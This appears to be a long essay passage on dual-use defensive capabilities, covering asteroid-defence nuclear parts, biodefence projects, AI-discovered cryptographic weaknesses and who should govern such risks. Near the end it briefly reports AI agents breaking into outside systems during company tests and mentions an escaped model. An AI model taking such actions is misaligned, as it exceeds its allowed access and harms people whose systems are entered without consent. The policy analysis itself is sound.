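The United States once kept nuclear warhead parts for possible use against asteroids, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a public summary of a classified report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The parts were canned subassemblies, major components that can contain highly enriched uranium, from a type of warhead that GAO did not name. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the country's warheads, had declared them excess and, until March 2013, planned to start taking them apart in fiscal year 2015. It then decided to keep them until senior officials had evaluated their use against asteroids.

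Asteroids do seem to have changed this decision, since the parts were otherwise going to be dismantled. But the weapons laboratories had also written a letter calling this type of subassembly an "irreplaceable national asset", a phrase that could describe almost any rare weapon part. The United States no longer makes highly enriched uranium, and the NNSA was keeping other subassemblies to reuse in refurbished warheads, to insure against ageing parts and to maintain a uranium reserve. If the laboratories wanted these parts for similar reasons, the asteroid argument may just have been the one that worked. The evaluation was not independent either, because the NNSA did it with support from Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives.

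The evidence gives less support to the suspicion that officials kept parts to protect jobs. Keeping so many subassemblies reduced work at the Tennessee site that takes them apart, and contractors there warned that it could lead to layoffs. An NNSA official told GAO that officials based the decisions on national security, not the site's workload.

It is unclear what happened to the asteroid parts. The NNSA declined to comment in 2014, according to a Wall Street Journal story reproduced in *Nukes for defence against asteroids?* (Tate, 2014). GAO later confirmed that the agency had carried out both of the report's recommendations, but these were about the dismantlement schedule. Correspondence in *Planetary defense canned subassembly retention letter* (Durso) shows that the NNSA processed a request for the laboratories' letter in 2019 and released documents. The letter might explain why the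 laboratories wanted the parts, but not what the government did with them.

### The charge of pretext and the laboratories' answer

The law professor James Green (2018), in *Planetary Defense: Near-Earth Objects, Nuclear Weapons, and International Law*, suggests that the asteroid threat is convenient for nuclear-armed states because it lets them present weapons they want to keep as a service to humanity, at a time when other countries are pressing them to disarm. He offers this as speculation, and thinks that states may also sincerely want to protect the planet.

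Sagan and Ostro had made a similar point in 1994, when they found it unsurprising that the idea appealed to parts of the defence establishment "at a time of declining budgets and changing missions". Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who wrote a book about Livermore, told the Center for Public Integrity that weapons designers took up asteroids because they had lost their mission when the Cold War ended. He said the designers' interest faded once American laboratories had new work maintaining warheads without testing them.

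The timing of the laboratories' interest has another possible explanation. In 1991 scientists identified the crater left by the dinosaur-killing impact, and in 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, so everyone had more reason to think about impacts in those years. The fading of that interest is better evidence for Gusterson's view, because the threat from asteroids remained. But the laboratories' interest later revived while their maintenance work continued, which is harder to explain as a search for a new mission.

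Some weapons designers' proposals went well beyond what asteroid defence required. At a meeting at Livermore in 1995, Edward Teller urged American and Russian designers to consider building large new nuclear weapons and putting them in orbit. The geophysicist Jay Melosh, who was there, found it "really bizarre" that former enemies were so willing to build the biggest bombs ever. In September 2013 the US Energy Department announced a research agreement with Russia and named asteroid defence as one of its subjects. The Center for Public Integrity obtained the 47-page agreement and found that it didn't mention asteroids. The two governments still had to choose specific projects, so asteroid work could have followed, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

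Dearborn wanted much less than Teller. He said that existing devices supplied all the energy needed, so nobody had to build or test new ones, and that keeping devices in orbit was impractical because they need regular maintenance. He had studied the problem in his own time for years, after hearing other researchers tell reporters that nuclear explosives wouldn't work. By his estimate, about a dozen scientists at the weapons laboratories had worked on it, none of them full-time, which is a very small effort if the aim was to save the laboratories. Even Melosh, who opposed the nuclear option, called him reasonable.

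People with no stake in keeping warheads have also supported the research. Mother Jones' *Blowing Up Asteroids* quotes Christopher Chyba, a nonproliferation expert at Princeton, who had "no qualms" about it because no survey could find every large object. Critics can have interests too. Melosh, who favoured ramming asteroids, had helped lead a NASA mission that rammed a comet in 2005. He argued that a nuclear defence would need bigger explosives than any in existing arsenals, but Dearborn, King and Santistevan all simulated devices of a megaton or less.

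So the charge of pretext looks weak against Dearborn personally, but it is harder to dismiss against the institution, because a laboratory can employ many sincere people and still give the most support to those whose ideas serve its interests. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists said he was "a little uneasy" about weapons laboratories pushing for asteroid work, though he accepted that it might be legitimate.

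### Explosions that governments called peaceful

Governments have given peaceful reasons for nuclear explosions, and some of those reasons were true. The United States and the Soviet Union set off about 150 nuclear explosions for civil and industrial purposes, according to Green. India also called its 1974 test peaceful, but other countries widely regarded it as a weapons test. Observers could not tell which it was by examining the device, because a peaceful nuclear explosive and a weapon are technically identical.

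China made a similar claim in March 1996, when it was the last country holding out against a complete ban on nuclear tests and asked for an exemption for low-yield "peaceful" explosions. Physics Today reported that its diplomats mentioned storing water or oil in craters, digging canals and warding off asteroids. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Big Bang Theory* called this an excuse. Just after another Chinese test, The Independent reported that China had dropped the request.

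China's request for low-yield explosions fits weapons research better than asteroid defense, because breaking up a large asteroid at short notice would probably take about a megaton. Still, China might have had a real concern about asteroids and abandoned it under international pressure.

### The asteroid case against abolition

Opponents of abolishing nuclear weapons use the same reasoning and, as Koplow notes, already cite asteroids. In January 2007 four American statesmen, including the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, called for a world free of nuclear weapons. Two months later NASA sent Congress a report that stressed how effective nuclear explosions would be against asteroids. Scientific American treated the report as a counterargument and replied that countries could decide on abolition without considering asteroids, because surveys would soon make the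 devices unnecessary. It added that an explosion is too imprecise to ensure that the asteroid doesn't return and hit Earth a few years later. A kinetic impactor followed by a gravity tractor could correct the path.

The surveys are far behind that schedule, and a gravity tractor is little help against an asteroid found late. Asteroids therefore remain a reason to keep a few nuclear explosives. John Remo's proposal, which Baum discussed, was for 10 or 20. Someone can consistently cite asteroids as a reason to keep the last 20 devices, but not as a reason to oppose cutting an arsenal from thousands to hundreds, because the asteroid mission would be just as well equipped after the cut. Asteroids also give no reason to keep the last few devices on missiles aimed at other countries, so a government that insists on keeping them there wants them for another purpose.

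### How the Biological Weapons Convention judges purpose

Negotiators faced this problem with germs, because researchers often need a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine against it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. Under this rule, a government's stated purpose has to fit what it holds, so its word alone is not enough. Testing a vaccine could justify a few grams of anthrax, but not several tonnes. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, even in small numbers.

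The convention has no inspectors to apply these rules. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, hiding part of it in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

American biodefence projects showed how hard it can be to apply the rules, even to a government that may be telling the truth. The New York Times revealed three of them on September 4, 2001. In Project Clear Vision, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and used it to produce harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

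Each project had a believable defensive purpose. Defenders need to know how far a bomblet can spread germs, whether terrorists could make germs unnoticed, and whether a vaccine will fail, but attackers would want to know the same things. The convention's main test, which considers types and quantities, could not settle whether the purpose was defensive, because the quantities were small and the types were the ones defenders feared most, which an attacker would also choose.

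Clear Vision was the hardest to defend, because of the separate ban on weapons. Officials said the model bomb lacked a fuse and other parts it would need to work, but US government lawyers disagreed about whether building it was legal. Bacchus was the easiest to defend, since it used no dangerous germ. The case for Jefferson depended on whether there was a safer way to test the vaccine, and American officials had already tried and failed to get a sample from Russia.

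Secrecy made all three look worse. The United States had not included them in the yearly declarations that convention members exchange. Six weeks before the newspaper's report, it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have let outsiders visit and investigate suspicious sites, arguing that the agreement would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The objection may have been sincere, but the rejection left other governments with little to rely on besides American assurances.

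### Four signs of a defensive purpose

These cases suggest four things that outsiders can look for:

| Sign | Suggests defence | Suggests another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | The owner has about as much as the threat requires | The owner has far more, or types that don't suit the threat |
| Safer substitutes | The owner pays for them, even though they could make the capability unnecessary | The owner neglects or opposes them |
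| Inspection | Outsiders can examine the work and the estimates behind it | Outsiders have to trust the owner |
| End date | The owner names a date or event after which it will stop | The owner keeps finding new reasons to continue |

A sign of defensive purpose is stronger evidence if it is hard to fake. Suppose an observer thinks a programme is equally likely to be defensive or a pretext. If, to use invented figures, 50 percent of defensive programmes accept surprise inspections but only 5 percent of pretexts do, accepting them makes a defensive purpose ten times as likely as a pretext. Refusing them is weaker evidence. It makes a pretext only about twice as likely as a defensive purpose, because half of defensive programmes also refuse. Any programme can easily mention asteroids in a press release, so doing that is hardly evidence at all.

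The retained warhead parts show mixed signs of a defensive purpose. GAO audited the programme, but the review had no announced end date. The government was also slow to pay for one important substitute. In 2014 a NASA official said that a $500 million infrared telescope could find more than 90 percent of asteroids over 100 metres wide within a decade, but that his $40 million annual budget could not cover it. NASA has since approved such a telescope. The delay suggests that the government as a whole was not treating asteroids as urgent, though it is weak evidence about the NNSA because that agency doesn't buy telescopes.

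### AI companies

A company that sells attack-capable AI to defenders profits from their fear of attack. That alone doesn't make defence a pretext, since vaccine makers also profit from disease. Laboratories had other reasons to build their general models, so the four signs are most useful for judging what laboratories do with those models after building them.

The convention's test of quantity works badly for AI, because a company can run one model as thousands of copies. A better test is which skills the company provides and to whom. Helping most defenders find flaws, while reserving help with complete attacks for authorised testers, fits a defensive purpose. Anthropic's access levels roughly follow this pattern.

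Spending on safer substitutes is stronger evidence of a defensive purpose. A shortage of reviewers and maintainers limits how quickly flaws are fixed, so a company that cared mainly about defence would pay for more of them, even if they never became customers. The free model use that Anthropic offered through Project Glasswing is weaker evidence, because it also introduces potential customers to the product.

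Outside tests, such as those by the UK's AI Security Institute, show what a model can do, but not why the company trained it that way. Inspectors would need to see internal records of training decisions, including what the company expected to earn.

A company can set limits for a particular model even though cyberattacks have no end date. For example, it could promise to delete a version trained specially for attack once a safer one could do the same defensive work. Restrictions on access can also be a pretext, so they need an end date too. If anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, withholding the company's own model from most defenders does little to protect the public and may mainly protect the company's favoured customers from competition.

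### Governments that also spy

Governments have a different conflict of interest, because their spies may want to use the same flaws that their defenders want to repair. The National Security Agency's handling of the flaw behind EternalBlue is an example. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret, and published the rules in 2017.

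The best sign of an agency's purpose is probably what it does with the flaws it finds. In 2015 the National Security Agency said that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't establish a defensive purpose, because the agency didn't say whether it had used the flaws before disclosing them, and the rest could have included the most dangerous ones. Suppose an agency uses AI to find 1,000 flaws, reports 950 within a week and keeps the 50 that are most useful for spying. The reports help defence a great deal, but the agency cannot be keeping the other 50 for defensive reasons.

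An agency can't publish a full list of the unrepaired flaws its AI has found, because that would help attackers. But the public learned about the asteroid parts from a summary published by auditors with access to secret information. Auditors could also report how many flaws an agency's AI found, how serious they were and how long the agency waited before telling the software makers, without identifying any flaw.

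## Who decides

The last of the six premises is that the owner has the authority to take the risk for everyone else, which it needs even if its purpose is plainly defensive. Governments partly settled who has that authority for nuclear explosives in space by treaty decades ago. Companies and governments are now deciding it for AI case by case, often in private.

### What space law forbids

The strictest rule is in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear explosions in space with no exception for saving the planet. SMPAG (2021), a summary by a legal working group that advises the world's space agencies, notes that the treaty also bars its parties from encouraging such an explosion or taking any part in it. A state that supplied only the rocket would probably break the treaty too.

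The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is narrower. It bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way, but it lets them send one through space. Koplow thinks a mission might stay within these limits if the device left Earth without completing an orbit and exploded at a distance from the asteroid. Some lawyers would go further and argue that a device for saving the planet isn't a weapon at all. The working group rejects that argument because it thinks the treaty is about what a device can do, whatever its owner says it is for. This seems the better reading, because otherwise any state could put a warhead in orbit and call it asteroid defence.

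Many countries without nuclear weapons belong to regional treaties that forbid them to encourage or authorise anyone's use of a nuclear weapon. On Koplow's reading of the Latin American treaty, a country in the path of an asteroid might violate it just by asking a nuclear-armed state for help.

All these rules restrict use far more than possession. The five states that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers need nobody's permission to design a device for asteroids, simulate it or hold warhead parts in reserve, as the United States did. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans possession, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Other countries therefore have a legal say over the mission but almost none over the years when the capability is held in reserve, which is when most of the added risk arises.

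Even the 1967 treaty that bans placing nuclear weapons in space depends on trust. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) notes that the treaty has no means of verification. The paper suggests combining satellite tracking, radiation detectors and launch-site inspections, since no single method is likely to be enough.

### Lawful ways to use a device

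Governments could amend these treaties or withdraw from them, but that can be slow, and an amendment would change the rule permanently when only one exception is needed. International law also excuses some illegal acts in an emergency. Under the doctrine of necessity, a state may break a rule if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The working group thinks this might cover a nuclear explosion if the threat is clearly established, nothing else would work and the mission does not seriously harm other states' essential interests. Koplow doubts that any of the recognised excuses quite fits.

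Necessity would excuse only the emergency mission, because a government that wanted to test a device years before anyone had found a threatening asteroid could hardly call the peril imminent.

Like Koplow, the working group sees more promise in the UN Security Council, but the council can override other treaties only when it finds a "threat to the peace". A resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto. If the council failed to act, the General Assembly could recommend a mission, but its recommendations aren't binding and can't make an illegal explosion legal.

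How much the veto matters depends on the asteroid. In *Exoatmospheric Plowshares*, Koplow (2019) distinguishes a certain global catastrophe from a crisis in which the impact is only probable or would devastate only one region. All five permanent members would share the danger of a global catastrophe, so none would have much reason to block an attempt to prevent it. Agreement would be harder to reach on a regional threat. In the 2025 exercise, the fictional asteroid was heading for Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, neither of which has a veto. A northward push that fell short could have dropped it on Europe, so France or Britain might have hesitated to approve one.

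Unrelated disputes could also obstruct a decision. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that urged states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members had voted for it, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already banned putting such weapons in orbit.

In Koplow's remaining case, which matters most for building in advance, one or more countries fear some future asteroid and want to develop, test and deploy a nuclear device before any threat appears. He has drafted a Security Council resolution to cover this case as well as the two emergencies. But the council would have difficulty justifying a finding that an undiscovered asteroid is a threat to the peace, and rival states would have good reason to be suspicious of the test. For now, there is a plausible legal route to using a nuclear device in an emergency,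 but it is very doubtful that there is one to testing it beforehand.

A veto could make a mission illegal, but a state with warheads and rockets could still act and defend its decision afterwards. Koplow expects some readers to say that governments would abandon the treaties if human survival were at stake, and replies that planning now would make that unnecessary.

The law is also stricter about paying for damage than about asking permission. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state whose spacecraft causes damage on the ground must compensate the victims even if it took every reasonable precaution. The working group thinks this would normally apply if a mission shifted an asteroid's impact from one country to another, though lawyers could argue about whether the spacecraft or the asteroid had caused the damage.

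### The unilateralist's curse

The veto lets one state block all the others, but the more common worry with AI is that a single developer can decide for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air, and have to decide whether to publish. If each is free to publish, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the consequences, even if all of them mean well.

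Suppose five developers are considering a risky step that is in fact a bad idea, such as publishing the parameters of a model that can carry out attacks. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 percent.

Requiring everyone to agree nearly removes this danger but creates the opposite one. If each developer also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a step that is a good idea, five vetoes will block a good step 41 percent of the time. A majority vote does much better on both counts:

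| Rule for five developers | Chance that a bad step goes ahead | Chance that a good step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely because developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and run similar tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of error would be 10 percent under every rule, so voting would not reduce it. Competition can also make each developer more likely to err. If fear of falling behind raised each one's chance of a wrong decision to 20 percent, the chance that at least one acted would rise to 67 percent, again assuming independence.

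Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group to some degree, such as by discussing the decision first or holding back unless most of the others would also act. This is good advice when one actor alone can expose everyone and nobody can undo it, as when a developer publishes a model's parameters. It matters less for a test inside one company, as long as the test stays inside. It is poor advice in an emergency, when waiting for a majority could lead to deaths.

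### Decisions about AI so far

Companies have made most of the decisions about AI that can carry out attacks. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. The people deciding how much risk was acceptable therefore had a large financial stake in the decision.

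The US government has the most developed procedure, though it covers only software flaws that its own agencies find or obtain. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an agency with a previously unknown flaw notifies a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA). Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board that includes the CIA and the Defense, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments then decides whether to tell the software's maker. It weighs the flaw's value for spying or criminal investigations against how many people use the software and how badly an attacker could hurt them. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision within a year.

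This at least ensures that defence is represented. But every member of the board is an American official, while the software's users may live anywhere. An agreement with whoever supplied the flaw can keep it out of the process. The number of flaws may also overwhelm the process. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers.

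The US government has followed much less procedure for AI models themselves. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

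Outsiders can hardly judge whether the system works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of what it has done about encryption. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but voters can't hold it to account for decisions they never hear about.

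The European Union has clearer powers but has barely used them. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents during tests, possibly in December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on December 4.

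Whether the law covers those break-ins is in dispute. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption applies to them. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could answer that they never meant to test in the real world. If that argument succeeded, a laboratory would face more legal scrutiny for a careful real-world test than for a closed test that accidentally reached outside systems. That can't be the exemption's purpose, and the people whose computers the agents entered had not agreed to either kind of test.

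In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger American law. It would require frontier laboratories to undergo risk assessments and outside testing and to have evaluators working inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

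David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford compliance teams that new competitors can't, and Anthropic would know more than any regulator about where to set the thresholds. But the waiting period would hurt the leaders most. In November one Chinese open-weight model was 64 days behind the best models in general ability, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of Anthropic's lead. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but it also shows a weakness, since an American law would not slow the Chinese developer.

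### The attack on HAWK

Code-breaking has tested all these arrangements at once. Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of the problems in use today, so the US standards agency, NIST, has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements. HAWK was a candidate digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check, for example, that it is connected to a real bank's website.

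HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid. One of the AI agents explored the idea and gave up, but another found the symmetry, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

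The expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK is a good example of how a company can look for weaknesses responsibly. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one at risk. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publication, and gave the US government and industry partners advance copies. Outsiders could also check the result easily. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run such an attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys.

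Other results are much harder to check. The model also sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. Finding the improvement took about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. If AI produces many results like that, authority to decide what to do about them may fall to the few people who can check them.

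Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this work, because the world is choosing new standards and can still drop the weak ones. His exception was if AI undermined all the hard problems at once. Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model broke something people already relied on, and thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry.

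### The dispute over code-breaking research

The question soon became practical when Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the affected systems. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

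The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to VandeHei, the laboratories had progressed much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They believed they plausibly could break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

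In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause or publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

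Later reports suggest that the pause is real and may lead to wider restrictions. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story of December 7, cites two unnamed people who said that Google had also paused. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users could do, and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

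*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the best-known case against slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should withhold details that threaten systems in use while others work out a response. But she argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in cryptography as the co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

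Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The reported figures lend his argument some support. Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Chinese laboratories would therefore need only about another month to build models as strong as those the Americans had when they stopped.

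Goldwasser and Soghoian show that a pause can't keep the mathematics secret for ever, but a delay may still be useful. A mathematical weakness can't be patched, so every organisation that uses the method has to replace it, and the government's deadlines for its most important systems are in 2030 and 2031. In the meantime, nobody can steal from the laboratories what they haven't discovered. Foreign researchers with equally good models might also take longer to find the same weakness if they didn't know where to look, although they now know from the December 2 announcement that there is something to find.

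Cryptographers credit the mathematician Michele Mosca with a rule for judging whether encrypted data is in danger. It is in danger if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until attackers can break the old method. If a hospital must keep medical records private for 20 years and needs five years to upgrade, the records are safe only if the attack is at least 25 years away. The NSA warns that adversaries already copy encrypted data to read later. Upgrading the encryption does not protect those copies.

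Early warning is valuable under this rule, because people who learn that *z* is smaller than they thought have a reason to shorten *y*. A pause in research prevents new warnings as well as new attacks. A pause of a few months makes sense if organisations use the time to replace weak encryption and the laboratories use it to secure their results. An indefinite pause is much harder to justify, because foreign laboratories would keep looking and American defenders might learn of the next weakness only after someone had used it.

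Whether the NSA should decide is a separate question. It has more expertise in code-breaking than any other part of the government, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the NSA also breaks codes to gather intelligence. If it saw every result first, it could read other people's messages until someone fixed the weakness, and it kept the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years. However, it issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected, which an agency interested only in spying would not have done.

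Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety is biased, and that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, should speak for the government on encryption. He also wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. The case for these briefings is strong. People learned from the announcement that something was wrong but not what it was, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Experts who knew the details could have told most people how worried to be without publishing the attack.

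### Companies, one government or an international body

None of the candidates is clearly the right one to decide. They have different strengths:

| | AI companies | One government | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Best on their own models, poor on foreign threats | Secret intelligence, but needs the companies' cooperation | Little of its own |
| Accountability | To owners, customers and courts | To voters and courts, if they know what it did | To member states |
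| Speed | Hours or days | Days to months | Months or years, and members may block it |
| People exposed but not consulted | No formal voice | Citizens have a voice, foreigners don't | Most states have a voice, though an unequal one |

Authority is weakest in the last row. Billions of people outside the United States use the encryption in question, but as far as anyone has reported, only American companies and officials decided what to tell them. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Microsoft's customers abroad had no more say over EternalBlue.

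Requiring the consent of everyone exposed would be too demanding. States run chemical plants and nuclear reactors near their borders without a vote in the neighbouring country, but under international law they are expected to take care to prevent serious harm across the border. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State, and ordered controls on the smelter as well as compensation. A government that lets its laboratories build attack-capable AI could reasonably accept the same duties to control the risk and compensate for harm. No treaty currently makes it pay for a break-in by an escaped model in the way the Liability Convention would make it pay for a misdirected asteroid.

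The approval a builder needs should also depend on the action. A company can search its own software, or a customer's with permission, without asking anyone else, because the people at risk have agreed. Publishing a model's parameters should require approval from outside the company. Requiring a majority of independent reviewers to agree would guard against one optimist better than letting the company decide alone or giving each reviewer a veto. A nuclear explosion in space already requires Security Council approval, at least formally.

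Emergency halts are the hardest to arrange, because they have to be quick and often secret at first. Of the three, only a government could order one in time. It could limit the damage to accountability by making each order expire after, for example, 60 days unless a court or an independent panel renewed it, and by publishing its reasons once the danger had passed. Some panel members could come from abroad. Before Anthropic published separate findings about lattices on November 30, it showed them to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, so experts outside both the company and the government can evidently see sensitive results before the public does.
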